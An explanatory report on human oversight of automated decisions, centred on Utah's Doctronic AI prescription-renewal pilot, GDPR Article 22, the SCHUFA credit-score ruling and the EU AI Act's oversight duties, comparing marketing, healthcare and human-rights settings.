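# Whether AI should act without human supervision in marketing, healthcare and human-rights settings, and what oversight it needs

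## What unsupervised AI is and how the three settings differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is unsupervised when its output takes effect without a person approving it first. Examples include an advertising system that picks an audience, writes the advert and buys the space; a program that renews a prescription and sends it to the pharmacy; and one that calculates a welfare debt and posts the demand. In supervised use, a person such as a doctor or caseworker has to approve the output first. Companies, health services and public authorities use AI in both ways, and much of the dispute over regulation is about which decisions need a person's approval.

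Unsupervised AI, in this report, is AI that acts without human supervision. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which means training a model on data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. How a model was trained does not determine whether people supervise it in use. Kaya and Bogers (2026) use the word in its everyday sense in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of recruiting at a Danish job portal, when they warn that unsupervised use of AI may amplify existing biases.

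An AI system's use is unsupervised if its outputs do not wait for approval, even if someone follows the system on a screen or reads a sample of its decisions at the end of the month. These kinds of monitoring differ a good deal, and specialists describe them with terms built around the word "loop".

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight of AI is usually divided into three types, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human over the loop, people set the system's limits and review its results in aggregate, not case by case.

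Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. They illustrate the difference with an established scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The levels are only one step apart on the scale, but a person who does nothing stops the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

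A prescription renewal shows what follows from this. The patient is invented, but the procedure comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which state officials and the company Doctronic signed in October 2025. A man who has taken amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, for years needs to renew his prescription. He opens an account, proves his identity and photographs the label on his pill bottle. The system reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks them against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks him what the drug is for and whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines to his answers and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the case to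 a physician (an "escalation"). It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

Suppose the man mentions that he gets dizzy when he stands up, and the system wrongly treats this as unimportant and approves the renewal.

With a human *in the loop*, each approval waits for review. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If she notices the man's dizziness, she stops the renewal and he gets a call instead of tablets. If she is busy, he waits, and so does every patient whose renewal was sound.

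In the simplest form of on-the-loop oversight, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy while a physician watches a live list and can cancel an entry. Utah's agreement uses a slower form, called retrospective review, for the next 1,000 patients. Physicians read every decision, but only after the system has issued it. Baum and Laux class this as delayed on-the-loop control, in which the correction comes too late for the decision at hand but changes how the system behaves next time. This description fits prescriptions imperfectly because they take effect over weeks. A physician who opens the file the next morning can still telephone the man about the other 89 days' tablets. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed review will become common because it can handle far more decisions than live monitoring.

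*Over the loop.* After those 1,250 patients, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, study the escalated cases each quarter and assess the system once a year. The chance that anyone reads this man's file is now at most one in ten, and by then he may have finished a 30-day supply. People exercised most of their control over his case before he logged in, when they chose the permitted drugs and set the rules for escalation.

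The stages are less clear-cut than this suggests. The patient can ask for a physician at every stage, and the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system, can also refer it to one. Even the last stage could count as "in the loop" if the process includes the pharmacy, since a pharmacist has to hand over the tablets. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The scheme was still at its first stage in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

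### Why "is there a human?" is too coarse a question

"Human in the loop" has more than one meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three sources: aviation, where an operator prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where someone authorises an attack; and machine learning, where people give feedback that a model learns from. The machine-learning sense does not involve checking decisions, so a company could truthfully say it had humans in the loop because they corrected its training data, even if nobody looked at what the system decided about a customer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name this kind of reassurance after "greenwashing". They advise readers who see "human in the loop" to find out whether it refers to training or to decisions, and what evidence there is that the person makes a difference.

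Even when a person approves each decision, the approval may be worth little. In *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop in the first stage "but the AI is still doing all the work". His description would fit doctors who read every file carefully as well as doctors who signed quickly. For Baum and Laux, someone who clicks "approve" without judging the case controls whether the decision goes ahead but does not oversee it, and a well-prepared person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in, may protect people better.

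A person can review an AI system's decision before, during or after the harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a system that picks out people for arrest. Officers may look at the evidence and release a suspect, but only after the arrest.

A physician who reads only the transcript of a renewal can judge whether the system reasoned well from the patient's answers, but can't tell what the patient left out. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed this problem by considering whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record.

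How long a reviewer needs for a proper check depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose employee reviews about 300 proposals a day from an AI system. Working eight hours without a break, the employee would have about 96 seconds for each, including proposals to freeze a customer's account.

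Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore covers whether human overseers can halt the entire system without reprisal and whether they have a maximum workload per shift.

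Good answers to all four still do not guarantee a good check, because people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). An outsider also cannot judge the check by counting how often reviewers overrule the system. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that if reviewers almost never overrule a system, it may be excellent or they may be relying on it too much. If they have to overrule it constantly, the EDPS concludes that the system was not fit for use to begin with.

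Oversight may also be divided among several people with different powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. The radiologist, the only one who has to look at the individual scan, overrides one faulty reading, while a safety officer looks for patterns across many. A committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

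### What each setting covers

*Marketing* here means targeting (choosing who sees an advert), writing adverts, bidding for advertising space, and running chatbots that sell. Bidding is almost necessarily unsupervised, since an auction for a slot on a web page is over before a person could read the offer. Companies can choose whether to supervise their chatbots. According to Wilson and colleagues, the British government's 2023 white paper on AI presented chatbots as needing little human oversight, in contrast to healthcare triage. That seems right for a bot that tracks parcels, but much less so for one that sells loans.

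*Healthcare* covers diagnosis, triage (sorting patients by urgency), prescribing, and advice given directly to patients. Some of these systems give their output to a clinician, who then decides. Others deal only with the patient, who is then the only person who can notice a mistake.

*Human-rights settings* cover decisions by public authorities on benefits, policing, migration and justice. In 2017, for example, Durham's police force in England began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. The term also covers human-rights work itself, where an organisation might use AI to translate testimony or search footage for evidence of abuses. Mistakes in this work can expose a witness or damage a case.

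Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Darapaneni and colleagues describe, assigns federal systems to four levels of impact. The level depends on whether the effects are reversible, how long they last, how vulnerable the people affected are and what recourse those people have. Systems at the top level must have a human in the loop. The table below compares the three settings on reversibility, recourse and four other points. Its entries describe typical cases, and cases within each column vary widely.

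| | Marketing | Healthcare | Human-rights settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a single error | Usually slight; serious if an advert exploits an addiction or hides a job or home from a group of people | From nothing to death | Loss of income, liberty or the right to stay in a country |
| Number of people reached | Up to millions in one campaign | One patient per decision, but a fault recurs in every similar case | One person or household per decision; every claimant if the rule itself is wrong |
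| Reversibility | The firm can withdraw the advert and refund a purchase; it cannot undo the influence | A physician can cancel a prescription until the patient takes it; a missed emergency may be final | The state can repay money, often late; it cannot give back time in detention |
| Can anyone check the correct answer? | Sales yes, and quickly; deception or unfair exclusion only with a special study | Often, through tests, the course of the illness or a second opinion | Entitlement yes, against the law; a prediction about someone in custody, hardly ever |
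| Does the person know, and did they consent? | They see the advert but seldom the reason they got it; consent is often a click | In Utah's scheme, yes to both; a patient whose scan a system sorts may not know | Often they do not know, and they can rarely opt out |
| Who can complain? | Customers, competitors and consumer bodies; one person's loss is rarely worth a claim | Patients, families and clinicians, to the provider, a regulator or a court | The person affected, by appeal or in court, if they learn of the decision in time |

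The number of people a flaw harms does not show how badly it harms each of them. A flaw that costs each of a million shoppers one dollar does as much financial damage as one that wrongly takes $10,000 from each of 100 benefit claimants, but the claimants may lose their homes, while the shoppers will not notice. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that harm from algorithms is usually small for each person and large in total, and that individual complaint procedures handle this kind of harm worst.

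The differences in the row on checking limit what testing can establish. A physician can compare a prescription renewal with the guidelines, and the outcome may later show whether the decision was right. If a court detains a man because a tool rates him dangerous, no one finds out what he would have done if released, so mistakes of that kind never appear in the tool's record.

Some systems fit more than one column of the table. An advert for a weight-loss drug is marketing with medical consequences. When an insurer's program denies payment for an operation, the decision is administrative, but the patient goes without care. Doctronic's free health assistant offers users a video visit with a physician for $39, so the same conversation can provide medical advice and lead to a sale. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids it to sell users' data or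 use them for advertising, even in anonymous form. In such mixed cases, the rows of the table are a better guide than the name of the setting.

### Five views

There are roughly five views on whether to allow unsupervised use. Some people think a human must make, or at least approve, any decision that seriously affects someone. Others would let a system act alone once it has met set conditions, with human review removed in steps. People with a more permissive view would let deployers (those who use a system on or for other people) automate as they see fit, provided they pay for the harm they cause. Supporters of bans think certain uses are unacceptable under any form of supervision. A fifth group would give control to institutions rather than rely on one reviewer per case. These institutions would require a justification and public approval in advance, audit the system in use and have the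 power to stop it.

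## The case for requiring a human decision

Medical associations, data-protection authorities and civil-rights groups are among those who want a person to make every serious decision. EU law has a similar rule, though with wide exceptions.

Supporters of requiring a human decision argue that a person deserves judgement by someone who can understand their situation, that someone must answer for the decision, that the person affected must get reasons and a chance to contest them, and that unusual cases need discretion. They tend to offer these arguments together, which obscures the fact that some require human approval before a decision takes effect, while others require only a human appeal afterwards. Appeals cost much less because reviewers see only disputed cases, so supporters of prior approval have to show why an appeal would not be enough.

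### Who holds this view

The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, made the medical case in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board on 25 June. The board had itself protested against Doctronic's prescription scheme. The College wants AI to "complement, not supplant" clinicians' judgement, and it objects to letting any system approve prescription renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It says the board should oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective, equitable and transparent, with appropriate physician oversight, accountability and reporting of harm.

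The College's position combines a principle with a demand for evidence, and the two are hard to reconcile. If clinical decisions must always rest on a professional's judgement, no trial result could justify leaving the physician out. But if good enough evidence could justify it, the College and Utah disagree only about what evidence is enough. "Appropriate physician oversight" could mean that a physician signs every renewal or reviews a monthly sample.

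The American Medical Association has long preferred the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist physicians and not replace them. In Europe, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats human intervention as a safeguard that has to work in practice. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights organisations, opposes any move away from what it describes as a prohibition on automated decisions with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026).

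### When each argument needs a person

The argument from dignity is about how an institution treats someone, whether or not it reaches the right answer. Its supporters object to credit scoring, for example, because nobody considers the individual applicant, even if the score is accurate for her group. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described how the German credit agency SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan. The agency assigns her to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. Suppose she missed payments during a year in hospital and has since gone back to work. A loan officer who listens to her can understand why she missed them.

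Human officials also sort people into groups, often in a hurry, and plenty of borrowers would rather have a quick, accurate answer than a sympathetic one. Supporters of prior human approval can reply that a borrower should be able to make someone listen, but this is a reason to give her a hearing, which prior approval need not include. An official who signs a file without hearing from her understands her situation little better than the software does. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) similarly criticises research on human control for mostly studying the professional who uses the system. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to the decision keeps room to understand, question and reshape it. After a refused loan, a full rehearing would give the borrower most of what she could ask for. A person already in detention has lost the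 liberty a hearing was meant to protect, so in those cases the hearing has to come before the decision takes effect.

Accountability seems a better reason to require prior approval. A program cannot lose a licence or be taken to court. If a physician approves a prescription renewal, the patient knows whose judgement to question, and the risk to the physician's career ought to make her careful. The American College of Physicians warns that AI renewals leave it unclear who is liable when a patient is harmed, and it wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone reduces physician review.

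Accountability requires only that somebody accept responsibility before decisions are made and answer for them afterwards. A company or hospital can accept responsibility for a million decisions at once, by contract or because a statute makes it liable. If a person must approve each case, a named individual becomes responsible too, which can make matters worse. When a reviewer has a minute and a half per file, the organisation can use her signature to blame her for errors she had no real chance of catching. Accountability supports prior approval only if having to sign makes reviewers more careful, which experiments would need to test.

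The SCHUFA case is the clearest example of why people need reasons. After a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but it claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights, and said that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU observed that a lender in this position generally lacks the information to explain the score. Without an explanation from the agency or the lender, OQ could hardly show that the reasons for her score were false.

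An appeal suits this argument well, because people can contest a decision only after it has been made. But for an appeal to work, the person must learn that a machine made the decision, get an explanation specific enough to dispute, and reach someone who can change the result in time. Winning an appeal is little use to a family that has already gone eight months without benefits. Ji adds that recourse usually begins after someone has decided what counts as a good outcome. A borrower can appeal her score but not the choice to judge her by one, and an official who approves cases one at a time is no better placed to question that choice.

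The strongest reason to require a human decision beforehand is that some decisions need judgment. A prescription renewal can look routine and still require someone to weigh new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses, drug interactions and whether the patient takes the tablets at all. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An appeal would not help here, because appeals correct wrongful refusals far better than wrongful approvals. The man who mentioned his dizziness and got his amlodipine anyway received what he asked for, so he has no reason to complain.

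A designer could have the system pass unusual cases to a physician and handle the rest. The system would then have to recognise unusual cases, which are often unusual because of something the designer did not foresee. High agreement with physicians is weak evidence that it can do this. If one renewal in 100 is dangerous, a system that approves everything will agree with careful physicians 99 per cent of the time and miss every dangerous case. The College likewise says that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

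Discretion lets an official make an exception for a deserving claimant, but it also lets him turn away one he dislikes. Prior review helps only if the reviewer notices what is unusual about the case. The College cites automation bias as a reason for keeping AI in a supporting role, but a clinician prone to that bias is a poor safeguard even when the AI only supports the decision.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

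The best-known legal version of this view is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody affected has invoked the right.

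The rule applies only if three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision. The court interprets the word broadly, so that it covers many kinds of act that affect a person, including the calculation of a credit score.
- The decision is solely automated, which means that no person took a meaningful part in it.
- It has a legal effect, such as ending someone's entitlement to a benefit, or a comparably serious one. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

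Most targeted advertising probably falls outside the rule, because an advert for shoes changes nobody's legal position and rarely affects anyone that seriously.

Article 22 also has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, any law that authorises automation must guarantee the same minimum rights and require the organisation to use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination.

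Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, including health data. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European version of Doctronic's scheme would therefore probably need each patient's explicit consent or a new law.

Article 22 thus requires a person to make the decision by default, but allows a person to review it afterwards if an exception applies. For a lender that can rely on the contract exception, the rule amounts to a right of appeal for applicants and a duty to tell them that it automates decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

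### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA's defence exposed a weakness in this scheme. The agency could say that it only supplied a credit score, and the lender could say that one of its employees made the decision. Neither would then have made a solely automated decision, even though the score had in practice determined the outcome.

The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would have allowed companies to get around Article 22. It would also have left OQ without an explanation, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and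 the lender would not have had the information to do so.

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, no one disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough. The difficult step was treating a score as a decision, and the court relied on the German court's account of how banks behaved to do so.

Credit scoring remains lawful under the judgment if one of the exceptions applies. This created a problem for Germany, because the referring court seriously doubted that national law provided a valid exception. The statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies calculate them. The judgment also does not specify how closely a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly". A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score meets that test, but one that treats the score as one item among several and lends to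 many people with low scores may not.

The same reasoning could apply outside banking. A welfare office that stops payments nearly every time a contractor's program flags someone looks much like the banks in this case, although a statute may authorise the office to automate.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act focuses on how a system is designed, whereas the GDPR focuses on a person's rights over a decision. The Act's human-oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, which are those intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, policing or migration, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

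Article 14, in the current text published by the European Commission, is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, as DLA Piper explains, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 27, certain deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and describe how oversight and complaints will work.

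Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person does not always have to approve every result. In some cases, it could be enough for a well-trained person to monitor the system with a working stop button. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can remove this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

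Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's organisation, where the provider has no control over motivation or working conditions. They also argue that a breach would be hard to prove, because a regulator would often need to know the right decision to show that someone relied too much on a system, and in many cases nobody knows it. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Awareness is a modest aim in any case, because it doesn't give reviewers more time for each file.

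An organisation cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising draft European Commission guidelines, reports that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work, but the Commission interprets this strictly. Most marketing is outside the listed uses, but targeted job advertising is included because it can determine who hears about a job.

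The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in recruitment, policing or migration. The new date for systems embedded in products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The GDPR and most of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act already apply.

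If a caseworker really considers a program's recommendation before she stops someone's benefit, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover it. Because of the delay, until December 2027 the AI Act does not oblige her employer to make sure that she has the training and authority to disagree with the program. Until then, the claimant has only the GDPR's more general protections, such as the duties of fairness and accuracy, and whatever national law adds.

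### Attempts to loosen the rule

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Business groups welcomed this as a clarification. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects on behalf of EDRi that "necessary" would depend on how a company had designed its service. For example, a lender could build a service without loan officers and then argue that automation was necessary because it had no staff to make the decisions.

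Member states seem to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) concluded in March that the change had apparently disappeared from the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position in October, and neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 among the changes. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin. On 17 November 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site Netzpolitik, still described the GDPR amendments as planned. Article 22 therefore applies as it stands for now.

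Britain has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now fully automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. British law therefore relies mainly on human review after the decision. This may be enough to provide reasons and accountability if the appeals work. It does much less to catch errors in unusual cases, because the person affected may never realise that something went wrong.

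### Reviewers in name only

Critics object that if "solely" in Article 22 means that no human took part, a company can avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve".

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, does not accept this reading. DLA Piper reports that the Board has consistently required human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The British statute similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article, links an €825 million fine against Uber to the kind of decisions that Article 22 restricts.

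An authority has to examine how the reviewer works to judge whether human involvement is meaningful, because a job title is weak evidence. Two lenders could each have an employee who refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, the employee sees the score and two buttons and has 40 seconds to decide. At the second, she sees the application and an explanation of the score, can phone the applicant, and can approve the loan without asking a manager. The refusal rates are identical, but only the second lender has a good claim that a person made the decisions.

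Records help to distinguish such cases. DLA Piper recommends that organisations log each override and the reasons for it, and trace successful appeals back to the fault that caused them. It also warns about workplaces where reviewers have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. A reviewer who is behind on her quota will then find it easier to agree, even if the policy gives her the authority to overrule the system.

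Meaningful review takes a lot of staff time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 300 proposals a day require 50 hours of work, or more than six full-time employees. An organisation that employs one person for this has to send fewer cases through the system, or rely on one of the legal exceptions and offer people an appeal.

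## The case for autonomy after proof, and Utah's prescribing pilots

Careful review takes time, and in medicine the people who do it are often scarce. Some people therefore argue that clinicians should approve an untested AI system's decisions but let it act alone once it has shown that it does the task well. Utah is the main test of this idea. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026), the Utah Department of Commerce presented the Doctronic scheme as the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. Utah has since signed similar agreements with other companies.

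### The comparison with existing care

Many prescription renewals fall far short of the ideal, in which a physician has the patient's full record open and considers whether the drug is still suitable. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinicians who cover for colleagues and approve refill requests from a queue, with little attention to recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill of a current medication, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose earlier records they usually cannot see. The Office concludes that requiring Doctronic to obtain a full health record would hold it to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

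For some people the alternative to an AI prescriber is no care. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and Doctronic's proposal to the state claims that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary-care physicians in at least some areas. A patient whose tablets run out before he can get an appointment goes without them. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* applies the same reasoning to India, where a review of 66 studies put the share of people who medicate themselves at 64.4 per cent. The alternative to an AI prescriber there would often be patients guessing which medicine to buy at a pharmacy.

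The other half of the argument is that clinicians are scarce, so a law that requires one for every routine act limits how many of those acts patients can get. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that using health workers efficiently was one reason for authorising the pilot. Medical Economics (2026) reports Doctronic's example of a person who has taken the same blood-pressure drug for two years and whose health has not changed. The company says that renewing the prescription takes little clinical judgement but still has to wait for someone's approval.

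That example assumes nothing has changed, which is what a review is meant to check. The comparison with existing care has other weaknesses, several of which the Office concedes. An emergency doctor who lacks the record can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember him. A long record also helps most in chronic illness, because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit.

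The Office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Doctronic can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician again, so it helps someone who is between doctors much more than someone who has never had one.

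Still, requiring approval can leave some patients without their tablets, and a fair comparison has to count them. Supporters of staged autonomy propose a trial in which clinicians check everything at first, so that the system adds little risk while it builds up a record, and check less as the record improves. This works only where somebody can tell whether the system was right, so the argument is much weaker for predictions about people in detention than for prescription renewals.

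### How the sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes named rules for a product for a limited time and monitors the result. Utah's legislature created one in 2024, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs it. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company whose product conflicts with a state rule can ask for relief from that rule, but the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

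Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. It lasts up to 12 months, and the Office can extend it twice or end it at any time for any reason. The company files monthly reports, which the Office must audit by law. The Office says the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the legislature or the regulator should change the rule for everyone.

In Doctronic's case, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division agreed that the Division would not treat AI renewals as unlicensed practice. Every renewal carries a physician's name, but they also agreed that the Division would not discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who has no contact with the patient or other providers. This is hard to reconcile with the Office's FAQ, which says that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched".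 Patients can still sue. But one argument for requiring a physician's approval was that she would be careful because her licence was at risk, and the agreement makes that risk much smaller for a physician who serves only as the named prescriber.

### The Doctronic agreement

An outside company checks the identity of the man with the amlodipine prescription, partly to prevent people from collecting extra refills through several accounts. The system then compares his name with the one on the bottle. If it cannot match the names or read the label, it turns him away and gives him an e-mail address for technical support. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, his case goes to a physician.

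The system then asks him the questions a careful physician would ask, but it has little to check his answers against. Surescripts records what pharmacies have dispensed. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out, a hospital may have stopped a drug last week while the record still lists the prescription as active.

The Office decided not to require access to patients' health records, because this would exclude many of the patients the scheme is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment. Patients could refuse both and give a reason.

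Much of the safety comes from restricting which drugs are permitted. The list had 192 entries at launch, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes controlled substances, injections and, according to the Office's memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. On this basis, the Office argues that requiring access to records would add little safety.

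A few pages later, the same memorandum weakens that argument by proposing precautions for four drugs on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, would need current laboratory results on file before later renewals. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The Office also wanted the system to ask patients on the three anti-clotting drugs about bleeding before each refill and to pass any worrying answer to a physician. These precautions are sensible, but they suggest that the original list was less conservative than the Office claimed. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache medicines.

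The system, the patient and the pharmacist can each refer a case to a physician. In the later stages, the pharmacist is the only professional who handles every approved renewal before the patient gets the tablets, and the only one in the process who does not work for Doctronic.

Under the signed agreement, review of prescriptions before they are issued ends after the first 250 patients. Some news reports described a different rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on a January 2026 Politico article, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

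The state's FAQ explains the difference. The threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total, and the parties later changed it to 250 within each group of medications. The FAQ does not date the change. Each group now advances separately, and only with the Office's approval. The change makes the test considerably stricter, because a good record with common blood-pressure tablets no longer allows the system to renew an anti-clotting drug that it has handled only a few times.

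If Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals a year and a physician needs three minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, whether the review comes before or after the prescription is issued. Patients get their tablets sooner if it comes after. In the third stage, physicians sample only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, which takes 25 to 50 hours, plus the time for escalated cases. The argument that autonomy would ease the shortage of doctors therefore depends entirely on this last stage, in which nobody reads most of the decisions.

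### The first five months

Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. According to TechTarget, a technology news publisher, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The physicians judged 69 per cent of its escalations appropriate.

For every 1,000 requests, this means the system recommends about 720 renewals, and a physician would disagree with about 65 of them. If the system escalated all of the other 280 requests, it sent about 87 to a physician without good reason. State officials have described the system as overcautious and welcomed this, and an unnecessary escalation only takes extra time. But a system can be too cautious with some patients and too lax with others. The 65 disputed renewals matter more, because under third-stage sampling about 60 of them would go to the pharmacy without a physician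 reading them.

It is less clear how dangerous the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are reassuring, but the lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, because a clinician still had to authorise every renewal and could stop a bad one.

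Physicians do not always agree with each other, so the 91 per cent also needs to be compared with their own rate of agreement. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, the system may be close to the highest score possible on this test. But the mistakes can differ even when the rates are equal. Two physicians may disagree over whether a patient needs a blood test this month, while the software may miss something both would have caught.

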